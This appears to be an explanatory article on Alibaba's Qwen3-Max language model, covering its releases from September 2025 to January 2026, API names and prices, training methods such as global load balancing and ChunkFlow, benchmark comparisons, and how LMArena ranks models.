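# Alibaba's Qwen3-Max: from the September 2025 preview to the January 2026 Qwen3-Max-Thinking release

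## What is Qwen3-Max, and which version came out when?

Qwen3-Max is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and it takes in and produces only text. Alibaba's Qwen team released it in four steps between September 2025 and January 2026: a preview, an official version, an unfinished "thinking" mode that reasons at length before it answers, and a finished model called Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It drew early attention when the preview took third place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and when Alibaba announced that the thinking version had scored full marks on two American mathematics contests.

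Alibaba sells access to Qwen3-Max but did not release its weights, the parameter values that would let other people run it on their own machines.

### The Qwen family and its closed top tier

Closed weights were unusual for Qwen. Alibaba launched the family in 2023, and by September 2025 it had released more than 300 open models from Qwen and from Wan, its line of image and video generators. Fintech News Hong Kong reported over 600 million downloads of these models and 170,000 derivative models.

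Alibaba kept the Max tier, the most capable in the family, on its own servers. Customers could reach it through the chat site Qwen Chat or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, dates the Max line from January 2025, and Alibaba kept the line closed until it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max that August. The name "qwen-max" is older, since Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LLMs* (2025), a price list from October 2025, still listed qwen-max versions from April 2024.

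Qwen2.5-Max, the direct predecessor of Qwen3-Max, came out in January 2025 under the API name qwen-max-2025-01-25. Several of Alibaba's claims about Qwen3-Max are comparisons with this earlier model. Alibaba later scheduled Qwen2.5-Max for withdrawal on 13 May 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models*.

### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve later predictions slightly. More parameters usually make a model more capable, though VentureBeat noted when the preview came out that many leading laboratories had recently been releasing smaller models.

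Qwen3-Max is a mixture of experts. Parts of the network are split into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B-A22B is named for its 235 billion total parameters and the 22 billion that are active for any one token. The total mostly determines how much memory a model needs, and the active number mostly determines how much computation each token takes. According to the Hugging Face page for *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, that later open model has 512 experts and uses 11 at a time, ten that the router picks and one that processes every token.

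Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The scores may come from fixed rules, such as whether a sum is correct, or from another model. "Instruct" in a model's name usually means that it has had this further training and answers directly.

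In thinking mode, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, while in non-thinking mode it answers immediately. Thinking tends to help with mathematics and logic, but it costs more because the model must also generate the reasoning tokens. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark score means little unless you know which mode produced it.

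The snapshot that produced a result also matters. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that a provider serves under a dated name. Providers also offer undated names, which they can point to a newer snapshot at any time.

### One model with two modes, then two models

The Qwen3 generation began on 28 April 2025 with eight open models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and two commercial ones. Each could work in thinking or non-thinking mode. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Deep thinking* (2025), a developer switches between the modes with a setting called enable_thinking.

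*Primers • Qwen3*, a tutorial that follows the Qwen3 technical report, lists four training stages after pretraining. The team first trained the model on examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems. Next it mixed in examples without reasoning, so that one model could respond either way, and it finished with reinforcement learning on general tasks.

In July the team separated the thinking and non-thinking modes again, releasing a non-thinking version of the 235-billion-parameter model on the 21st and a thinking version on the 25th (Willison, 2025, *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*). When Qwen3-Max arrived, Alibaba was selling some models with both modes and releasing others with only one, and Qwen3-Max itself went through both arrangements over the next five months.

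### The four releases

Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026) is the dated log of changes to Model Studio, the platform through which Alibaba sells API access. It is the best source for the dates below, though it has one gap in September.

| Date | Marketing name | API name | Modes | Tools | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | qwen3-max-preview | Non-thinking | Tool calling | Qwen Chat, Alibaba's API, OpenRouter |
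| About 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max, or Qwen3-Max-Instruct | qwen3-max; snapshot qwen3-max-2025-09-23 | Non-thinking | Tool calling, with further training for it | Qwen Chat, Alibaba's API |
| 3 November 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking (preview) | qwen3-max-preview, with thinking switched on | Thinking added to the existing non-thinking mode | Tool calling | Qwen Chat, Alibaba's API |
| 26–27 January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | Both | Built-in web search, web extractor and code interpreter in thinking mode | Qwen Chat, Alibaba's API |

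The preview was a non-thinking model. VentureBeat reported that when users asked about reasoning, Qwen team researcher Binyuan Hui replied that it was "on the way". People could use the preview through Alibaba's own services or through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models.

Alibaba released the official model in September 2025 at its Apsara conference (Yunqi in Chinese). GMT8 Press' *Alibaba releases Qwen3-Max, surpassing GPT5 in performance* (2025) is dated 24 September, a day after the date in the snapshot's name. Alibaba's log has no September entry for this release. Its only entry for the official model is from 4 January 2026, when the company changed where customers could buy it by adding it to a new "Global" service with its entry point in Virginia.

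The final version also has more than one date. Its snapshot name refers to 23 January. Song reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* that Alibaba released it late on Monday (26 January). The log entry followed on 27 January.

Unlike the first release, the final version came with tools that Alibaba ran itself. With ordinary tool calling, a developer describes some functions to the model, the model replies with a request to use one, and the developer's own program carries out the request and returns the result. The tools Alibaba ran over the API were web search, a web extractor that pulls the text out of a page, and a code interpreter that lets the model write and run programs. In Qwen Chat they were search, memory and the code interpreter. Alibaba Cloud said the model now chose when to use them, whereas users had previously picked a tool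 before each task. The new API also accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so programs written for those companies' models could call Qwen3-Max-Thinking with few changes.

### Names that mislead

For almost three months, "Qwen3-Max-Thinking" had no API name of its own. On 3 November, Alibaba released it as a thinking mode for qwen3-max-preview, the model name from 5 September. The newer, official September release, qwen3-max, never gained a thinking mode. At the end of December, Alibaba Cloud still listed qwen3-max-preview as the only Max model with a thinking mode, which was off by default.

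Alibaba was using the name Qwen3-Max-Thinking well before it released the model. Alibaba Cloud's September announcement, *Qwen3-Max*, reported that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had scored 100 per cent on the two contests, with a code interpreter and extra computation at answer time, but described the model as "still under active training". Nobody outside Alibaba could use it then. Some reports from the conference missed this. Fintech News Hong Kong, for example, described Qwen3-Max as available in both Instruct and Thinking modes, although Alibaba's price list stated a month later that Qwen-Max did not support deep thinking.

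When the thinking preview opened to users, Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* presented the perfect scores as though they had been measured on that preview. Alibaba had announced the scores in September, about six weeks earlier, for a version still in training and with a set-up that a plain request to qwen3-max-preview did not reproduce.

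The undated name qwen3-max is also ambiguous, so a test result that uses it needs a date and a region to show which model was tested. In October 2025 the name meant the September snapshot. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026), by 16 February 2026 it meant the January snapshot for customers in Singapore and Beijing, but still the September snapshot for customers of the Global service in Virginia. The same request could reach a model with thinking and built-in tools in one region and a model with no thinking mode in another.

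Even the name "Instruct" no longer refers to a single model. In March 2026 the Hong Kong Polytechnic University added the January snapshot to its campus AI service twice, once as Qwen3-Max-Thinking and once as Qwen3-Max-Instruct (PolyU, 2026). Both entries carry the date 2026-01-23, so they are most likely the two modes of one model.

### Context window and prices

The context window, the amount of text a model can handle in one request, was 262,144 tokens in all four releases. That is eight times the 32,768 tokens Alibaba gave Qwen2.5-Max in Singapore. A Qwen3-Max prompt could be up to 258,048 tokens long. The limit on the answer rose from 32,768 tokens when the preview came out to 65,536 by late October. In thinking mode, the model could write up to 81,920 tokens of reasoning and then an answer of up to 32,768.

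Alibaba charged per token, and the rate rose with prompt length and varied by region. The table lists February 2026 prices in US dollars per million tokens, with input first and output second.

| Prompt length | Singapore, all versions | Beijing, preview and September release | Beijing, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K tokens | 1.20 / 6.00 | 0.861 / 3.441 | 0.359 / 1.434 |
| 32K to 128K | 2.40 / 12.00 | 1.434 / 5.735 | 0.574 / 2.294 |
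| 128K to 252K | 3.00 / 15.00 | 2.151 / 8.602 | 1.004 / 4.014 |

Singapore prices were the same as in October 2025, so customers there paid no more per token for the final version than for the September release. The price fell in Beijing. Reportify's *Alibaba slashes Qwen3-Max model charges up to 50%* attributes the cut to competition among Chinese providers and describes Qwen3-Max as one of Alibaba's most expensive models at its September launch. By February, the final version cost 53 to 60 per cent less in Beijing than the September release, which kept its old price.

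The two modes have the same price per token, but replies with reasoning cost more because Alibaba bills the reasoning as output. At the lowest Singapore rate, a direct answer of 500 tokens costs 0.3 cents, while a reply that used the whole allowance for reasoning and answer would cost about 69 cents. Most replies cost far less than that maximum, but using longer reasoning to improve accuracy raises the cost of every question.

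Access to the older versions was temporary. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* sets a notice period of three months for shutting down a stable model and 14 days for a preview. The reseller EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Preview* page gives 10 October 2026 as the retirement date of qwen3-max-preview. Alibaba retired a batch of models that day, but its policy page does not name them. If the reseller is right, nobody outside the company can now rerun a test on the thinking preview, because Alibaba never gave it a dated snapshot or released its weights.

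### What Alibaba did not publish

No technical report on Qwen3-Max appears to exist. The September announcement cites the report on the earlier Qwen3 models and two papers on training methods, and the January announcement cites only itself. Both are short web articles with benchmark tables but little detail on how Alibaba ran the tests.

Alibaba gave Qwen3-Max's total size as "over 1 trillion" parameters but never stated how many are active for each token, which is the most important missing figure. It also didn't state the number of experts or layers, and its documentation has a standing note that the parameter sizes of its commercial models "are not disclosed". Without the active count, outsiders cannot calculate what an answer from Qwen3-Max costs to produce, or compare its computation per token with that of a smaller open model. Alibaba chose to withhold these figures for its closed tier,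 though it publishes them for its open models and in 2026 gave the active count for Qwen3.8-Max, 95 billion out of 2.4 trillion.

Alibaba said it pretrained the model on 36 trillion tokens but did not say where the text came from. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, The Batch's article on the September release, lists the specific training data and methods as undisclosed. The January announcement credits "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning" but gives no amount, so readers cannot compare the compute used with the improvement in scores.

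Neither announcement has a section on safety. Alibaba also seems not to have issued a system card, the document in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe a new model's risks and how they tested for them. Alibaba may have done such testing internally, but it published no results that others could check, even though the model could search the web and run its own code by January 2026.

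## How was the trillion-parameter model trained, and what did the extra size gain?

Alibaba described the pretraining of Qwen3-Max in a few sentences in its September announcement. The model has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the company's previous top general model, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen3 technical report gives the same token count for the open Qwen3 models, so Alibaba apparently made the model larger without increasing the amount of training text.

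Alibaba Cloud reported that the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, never spiked during Qwen3-Max's pretraining. Spikes sometimes occur in large runs, and engineers usually respond by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model or changing the mix of training data. Alibaba Cloud said it needed to do neither, and it credited the mixture-of-experts design that Qwen3-Max shares with the rest of Qwen3. A smooth run saves time and money, but it is little evidence of how good the finished model is.

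Alibaba also reported a 30 per cent relative rise over Qwen2.5-Max in "model FLOPs utilisation", the share of the chips' theoretical computing capacity that goes into the model's own arithmetic. If Qwen2.5-Max had used 30 per cent of that capacity, Qwen3-Max would have used 39 per cent. Alibaba attributed the gain to PAI-FlashMoE, its software for pipeline parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers of the network and data passes from group to group.

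Qwen3-Max's training lost one-fifth as much time to hardware failures as Qwen2.5-Max's had. When a chip fails in a large cluster, the run usually stops and engineers restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, losing the work done since then. Alibaba Cloud credited better scheduling and two tools, SanityCheck and EasyCheckpoint, but didn't describe them.

These figures are all relative to an earlier model, for which Alibaba gave no absolute figures. Alibaba also did not disclose the number of chips or the length of the training run. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen3-235B-A22B, with its 22 billion active parameters. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for Qwen3-Max because Alibaba has not published its active parameter count.

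### Balancing the experts over the global batch

Alibaba disclosed more about two of its methods, which its researchers had already published. One spreads work evenly across the model's experts.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, improve and receive even more tokens, while the parameters in the others are underused. Uneven routing also slows the hardware, because experts run on different chips and every chip has to wait for the busiest one.

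The standard correction is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the ordinary prediction loss. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, based one such penalty on how widely the number of examples varied from expert to expert. Qwen uses a later form:

L = N × (f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_N p_N)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens the router sends to expert i, and pᵢ is the average score the router gives that expert. The penalty is high when the experts with the highest scores also receive the most tokens. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of the busiest experts.

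The penalty depends on which tokens are used to calculate it. A global batch is all the text that the model processes between parameter updates, often around a thousand sequences. Each group of chips works on a small part of it, called a micro-batch, which may hold only a few sequences and often comes from a single subject area. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most open training software calculated the penalty inside each micro-batch and then averaged the results.

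An example with four experts shows why this matters. Suppose one micro-batch contains only code, and the router splits its tokens equally between experts 1 and 2. Another of the same size contains only prose, and the router splits its tokens equally between experts 3 and 4. Suppose also that the scores match these shares.

| Tokens in the calculation | f and p for experts 1 to 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
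| Code only | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Prose only | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2 |
| Both together | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 × (4 × 1/16) = 1 |

When f and p match, the loss cannot be lower than 1. The loss averaged over the two micro-batches is 2, and training can lower it only by sending code to the prose experts and prose to the code experts. The loss calculated over both micro-batches together is already at its minimum, so each pair of experts can keep specialising.

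The global calculation needs little extra communication because the chips only have to exchange one number per expert. The formula is linear in the scores, so each group of chips can combine its own pᵢ with the fᵢ of the whole batch, and the average over the groups equals the global loss. The code micro-batch in the example would then give 4 × (¼ × ½ + ¼ × ½) = 1. If there are too few chips for a whole global batch, they process it in several rounds, and a buffer adds up the token counts until the next update.

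Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch with narrow and wide balancing. The table shows the models' perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
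|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6 → 43.5 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B / 2.54B | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with buffer | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

The team also ran two other benchmarks. Only one of the sixteen benchmark comparisons showed the opposite result, by less than a tenth of a point. Most of the improvement in perplexity came by the time the calculation covered 128 sequences. Expanding it from 2 sequences to 8 helped more than activating six experts per token instead of four, although the extra experts add far more computation.

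Nearly all of the gain from the wider calculation comes from the variety of the text, rather than from the less noisy estimate that more tokens give. The researchers tested this by drawing a random sample from the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167). Weakening the micro-batch penalty lowered perplexity only to 8.154 at best.

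Starting global balancing earlier also helped. In 100,000-step runs, a model that balanced globally from the start ended at a perplexity of 7.199, compared with 7.283 for one that switched to global balancing after 10,000 steps and 7.383 for one that never switched. Routing patterns seem to settle early in training and are then hard to change.

The experts did specialise with global balancing. Many handled more than 20 per cent of the mathematics tokens, whereas with micro-batch balancing Qiu and colleagues found no expert that handled more than 15 per cent of the tokens in any of three domains they compared. Several kinds of Chinese text relied on many of the same experts, few of which were also used for code. Global balancing made each training step of the 43-billion-parameter model take 5.8 per cent longer, mainly because tokens were spread less evenly among the experts within each micro-batch.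 Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty to the global one cut the slowdown to 2.6 per cent, with a small loss of quality.

These results make the method a sensible choice for Qwen3-Max, but the largest test model had less than a twentieth of Qwen3-Max's parameters and trained on one three-hundredth of the tokens. Alibaba has not published a comparison at the trillion-parameter scale. The method also can't explain differences between Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-235B-A22B, because the Qwen3 technical report describes the same loss for the open models.

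### Training on texts of very uneven length

ChunkFlow, the other published method, deals with long texts. *Efficient Long Context Fine-tuning with Chunk Flow* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, ICML, 2025) starts from the fact that even data for long-context training consists mostly of short texts. In LMSysChat1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, more than 90 per cent of the sequences are shorter than 1,000 tokens, while the longest has about 303,000.

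A training set-up sized for the longest sequences wastes capacity on shorter ones. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, memory use peaked at 75 gigabytes, but 97.7 per cent of the steps needed less than 45 gigabytes. Sequences of up to 256,000 tokens required 16 chips instead of 4, and splitting the work that way cut training performance on the shorter sequences by about 65 per cent.

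ChunkFlow first turns every batch into chunks of similar size by cutting long sequences into pieces and packing short ones together into as few chunks as possible. In an example from the paper, a batch of 16 sequences becomes seven chunks. One long sequence fills four of them, and the other 15 share three.

A long text can be split into pieces because each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it. ChunkFlow runs the pieces through the network in order and stores their keys and values, the intermediate results that later tokens need. It then goes through the pieces in reverse to work out how the parameters should change. This backward pass also uses other intermediate results, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. ChunkFlow therefore keeps the activations of only K pieces at a time and recomputes the rest as needed. With four pieces and K = 1, the first three go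 through the forward calculation twice.

Memory use then depends mainly on the chunk size. With chunks of 4,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 47.5 GiB for texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 50.8 GiB for texts of up to 256,000.

Chunks of equal size can also reduce idle time in a pipeline, where one long sequence can leave the other chips waiting. Yuan and colleagues worked through an example with a four-stage pipeline and four sequences of relative lengths 1, 1, 2 and 4. The chips were idle 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for four sequences of equal length. Chunks of length 2 reduced the idle time to 54.1 per cent with K = 1 and 47.8 per cent with K = 2. Chunks of length 4 raised it to 60 per cent, because there were too few chunks to keep the pipeline full. Very small chunks are also inefficient, because each gives a chip too little work at once, so the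 team searched for the best combination of chunk length and K for each model.

In tests on Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, ChunkFlow was up to 4.53 times as fast as Megatron-LM, the widely used training system the team built it on. For Qwen3-Max, Alibaba Cloud reported a threefold gain over context parallelism, which divides each long sequence among several chips. The two figures are not comparable because the baselines differ. The paper's experiments covered only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The team expected the method to work for pretraining on long texts too, but the paper didn't test this. The threefold gain is therefore Alibaba's claim alone, though the published results make it plausible. The company also said ChunkFlow let it train Qwen3-Max with contexts of a million tokens, about four times the length it offered to customers.

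### Alibaba's comparison with the smaller model

When the preview came out, Alibaba said it outperformed Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, the July 2025 update of Qwen3-235B-A22B, in internal benchmarks and with early users, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3-Max-Preview, its largest language model yet*. The fair comparison is with the update's non-thinking model, because the preview did not yet have a thinking mode.

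VentureBeat's *Qwen3-Max Arrives in Preview with 1 Trillion Parameters* lists the five tests that Alibaba chose:

- SuperGPQA asks graduate-level questions from a wide range of disciplines.
- AIME 25 consists of the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest for American school students.
- LiveCodeBench v6 sets recent programming problems, in this case from February to May 2025.
- Arena-Hard v2 uses another model, here GPT-4.1, to judge answers to difficult user requests against those of a reference model.
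- LiveBench mixes several kinds of task that have checkable answers.

Aigazine's *Alibaba's Qwen3 Models Set New Benchmark Records* gives the preview's scores. The smaller model's scores come from Qwen's Hugging Face model card, which also lists scores for the original non-thinking mode from April 2025.

| Test | 235B, April 2025 | 235B, July 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Gain over July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
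| SuperGPQA | 48.2 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 2.0 |
| AIME 25 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 80.6 | 10.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 32.9 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 5.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 52.0 | 79.2 | 86.1 | 6.9 |
| LiveBench | 62.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 3.9 |

The preview scored higher than the July model on all five tests. Its clearest lead was in mathematics, where the AIME 25 score rose from 70.3 to 80.6, or about three of the 30 problems. The July update had brought larger gains on all five tests without adding parameters, raising the AIME 25 score from 24.7 to 70.3. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, but the July gain on AIME 25 is still much larger than the preview's, which came with a model four times as large.

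Thinking also made more difference than size. Qwen reported that the thinking version of the July model scored 92.3 on AIME 25 and 74.1 on LiveCodeBench v6, far above the preview. It scored slightly higher than the preview on SuperGPQA, with 64.9, and slightly lower on LiveBench, with 78.4. It needed much longer answers to reach these scores.

The preview's lead cannot be attributed entirely to size, because Alibaba also had about six more weeks to improve its instruction data and reinforcement learning. It did not disclose how these differed between the two models. Comparing the base models' scores after pretraining would come closer to isolating the effect of size, but the September announcement includes no scores for Qwen3-Max-Base.

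### The September release and its two headline scores

For the official release, Alibaba emphasised programming and tool use. Qwen3-Max-Instruct scored 69.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which means it solved about 348 of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives the report and the project's code and writes a change, which the project's own tests then check. Results also depend on the number of attempts and on the software that lets the model open files and run commands, neither of which Alibaba Cloud specified.

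The other headline score was 74.8 on Tau2-Bench, where the model plays a customer-service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. It talks to a simulated customer, calls tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules. The Decoder reported that this score put the model ahead of Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Alibaba did not explain how it combined the results for the three businesses into one score. For the smaller, non-thinking July model, Qwen had published separate scores of 74.6 for the shop, 50.0 for the airline and 32.5 for the telephone company, a simple average of about 52.

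That looks like a large return on size, but independent measurements point to a different cause.

### Independent results

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran the same ten benchmarks on both sizes. Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 Instruct* and *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507 (Reasoning)* give its results for the July models, LLMBase gives those for the preview, and Design for Online's *Qwen: Qwen3 Max* gives those for the September release. The last row of the table is a plain average of the ten scores.

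| Test | 235B, July, non-thinking | Qwen3-Max-Preview, non-thinking | September release, non-thinking | 235B, July, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.8 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10.6 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
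| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 52.4 | 65.1 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 36.0 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 42.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 46.1 | 48.0 | 44.1 | 51.2 |
| Long-context reasoning | 31.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 | 67.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 15.2 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 13.6 |
| Tau2-Bench, telephone company | 33.3 | 32.7 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Average | 45.5 | 48.7 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

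The preview beat the smaller non-thinking model by about three points on average. It was clearly better at programming problems and long documents, hardly better at science questions, and no better on Tau2-Bench. The September release scored almost seven points higher than the preview. Most of this gain came from Tau2-Bench, where the score more than doubled within three weeks. Alibaba had not built a larger network in the meantime, so the improvement in tool use must have come from further training.

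The Batch's article *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* reported that Qwen3-Max scored "just behind the smaller Qwen3-235B-A22B" on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The article did not specify which of the July models was ahead, but it was almost certainly the thinking one. On the ten tests in the table above, the thinking model leads the September release by about two points, while the non-thinking model trails it by ten. The comparison was therefore between a large model that answers directly and a smaller one that reasons first, so it does not isolate the effect of size.

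The ranking also depends on which tests are used. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3 Max Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the September release a score of 31 on version 4.0 of the index. The smaller model scored 25 without thinking and 29 with it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (2026). Version 4.0 omits AIME, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, where the thinking model led, and keeps Tau2-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard, where Qwen3-Max led.

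The two models also score almost the same on the combined index of the research group Epoch AI. Qwen3-Max has 142 points, which placed it 13th among the 139 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time of release. An open Alibaba model of 25 July 2025 has 143, and Epoch AI's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Jul 2025)* confirms that this is the thinking version. This again compares a non-thinking model with a thinking one, so it cannot show that the extra parameters were useless.

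Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the preview cost more than the smaller "Qwen 3 (235B)" but "often performs worse". Its evaluation of 8 September 2025, *Qwen 3 Max Preview*, placed the preview generally in the middle of the field and outside the top 20 on most benchmarks, with a score of only 17 per cent on a test of financial research. Vals AI did not name the version or mode of the smaller model, so this comparison is hard to weigh against the other findings.

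The price difference is clearer. Dataconomy lists the smaller non-thinking model at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.80 per million output tokens. Qwen3-Max cost about twice as much per output token, even at the lowest Singapore rate. Customers could also download the smaller model and run it themselves.

More parameters might help factual recall, since a model without a search tool has to store its facts in them. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Epoch AI measured 49 per cent for Qwen3-Max and 40 per cent for the thinking 235B model, even though the smaller model was ahead in science and mathematics. But training can also change recall a lot. Qwen reported that the non-thinking 235B model's score on the original SimpleQA rose from 12.2 to 54.3 between the April and July versions, which had the same number of parameters.

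## What did third place on LMArena mean?

LMArena users ask a question, see two answers, and vote for the one they prefer without knowing which models wrote them. LMArena does not check whether the answers are right. Alibaba's claim that the preview ranked third was based on these votes. A copy of the ranking from October 2025 supports the claim, but under LMArena's rules a model with only the tenth-highest score can rank third.

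### From votes to scores

The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project centred on the University of California, Berkeley, and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how voting works. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the team filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name.

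Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Chiang and colleagues instead use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for estimating strength from paired comparisons. Each model m has a strength ξₘ, and the probability that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one. The method can also compare two models that were never paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

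The leaderboard shows the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With R for a model's score, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 10 points to about 51 per cent. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so they would stay the same if every model gained 50 points.

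The votes mostly concern short chats. The 243,000 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, with 95 tokens per request and 269 per answer. About 77 per cent were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese. The researchers found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so the votes are some evidence of quality. But they are little evidence of whether a model can repair a large program or work through a long series of tool calls.

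### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, sometimes regardless of what is in them. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, proposed a correction called style control, which adds four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The program uses the votes to estimate the γ terms, which measure how strongly each feature influences voters. If style explains some of a model's wins, the γ terms account for that effect and the estimate of the model's own strength falls.

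For length, z is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart.

When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The researchers acknowledged that the formula can't fully separate length from quality, because a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

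The text leaderboard apparently used style control by default when the preview joined. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes in August 2025 that the search leaderboard would return to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there. The text ranking without style control remained available. Alibaba Cloud later quoted a sixth place from that ranking for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview and wrongly described it as independent of response style, although only the style-controlled ranking adjusts for style.

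### How ten models can share three ranks

A score calculated from a limited number of votes is uncertain, so LMArena gives each one a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. It then ranks the models by this rule:

rank of m = 1 + the number of models whose lower bound is above m's upper bound

Rank 3 therefore means that exactly two models are clearly ahead. A model with a higher score doesn't count if its interval overlaps the ranked model's.

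Chiang and colleagues show that this rule is unlikely to rank any model lower than it deserves, but it doesn't offer the same protection against ranking a model too high. A model's leaderboard rank is therefore roughly the best position consistent with the votes. Counting every model whose upper bound is above m's lower bound would instead protect against ranking m too high.

Shared ranks became more common on 23 July 2025, about seven weeks before the preview joined, when LMArena began reducing the influence of match-ups that occur very often. This new weighting made the intervals wider, which produced more ties. LMArena also replaced bootstrapping, which recalculates the scores on many random resamples of the votes to see how much they vary, with a direct formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

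### Where the preview stood

Qwen3-Max-Preview joined the text leaderboard on 8 September 2025, three days after its release. Later that month, Alibaba Cloud said the model ranked third, ahead of GPT-5-Chat, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5. GMT8 Press shortened this to "surpassing GPT5" in a headline, although LMArena listed GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting separately, as gpt-5-high.

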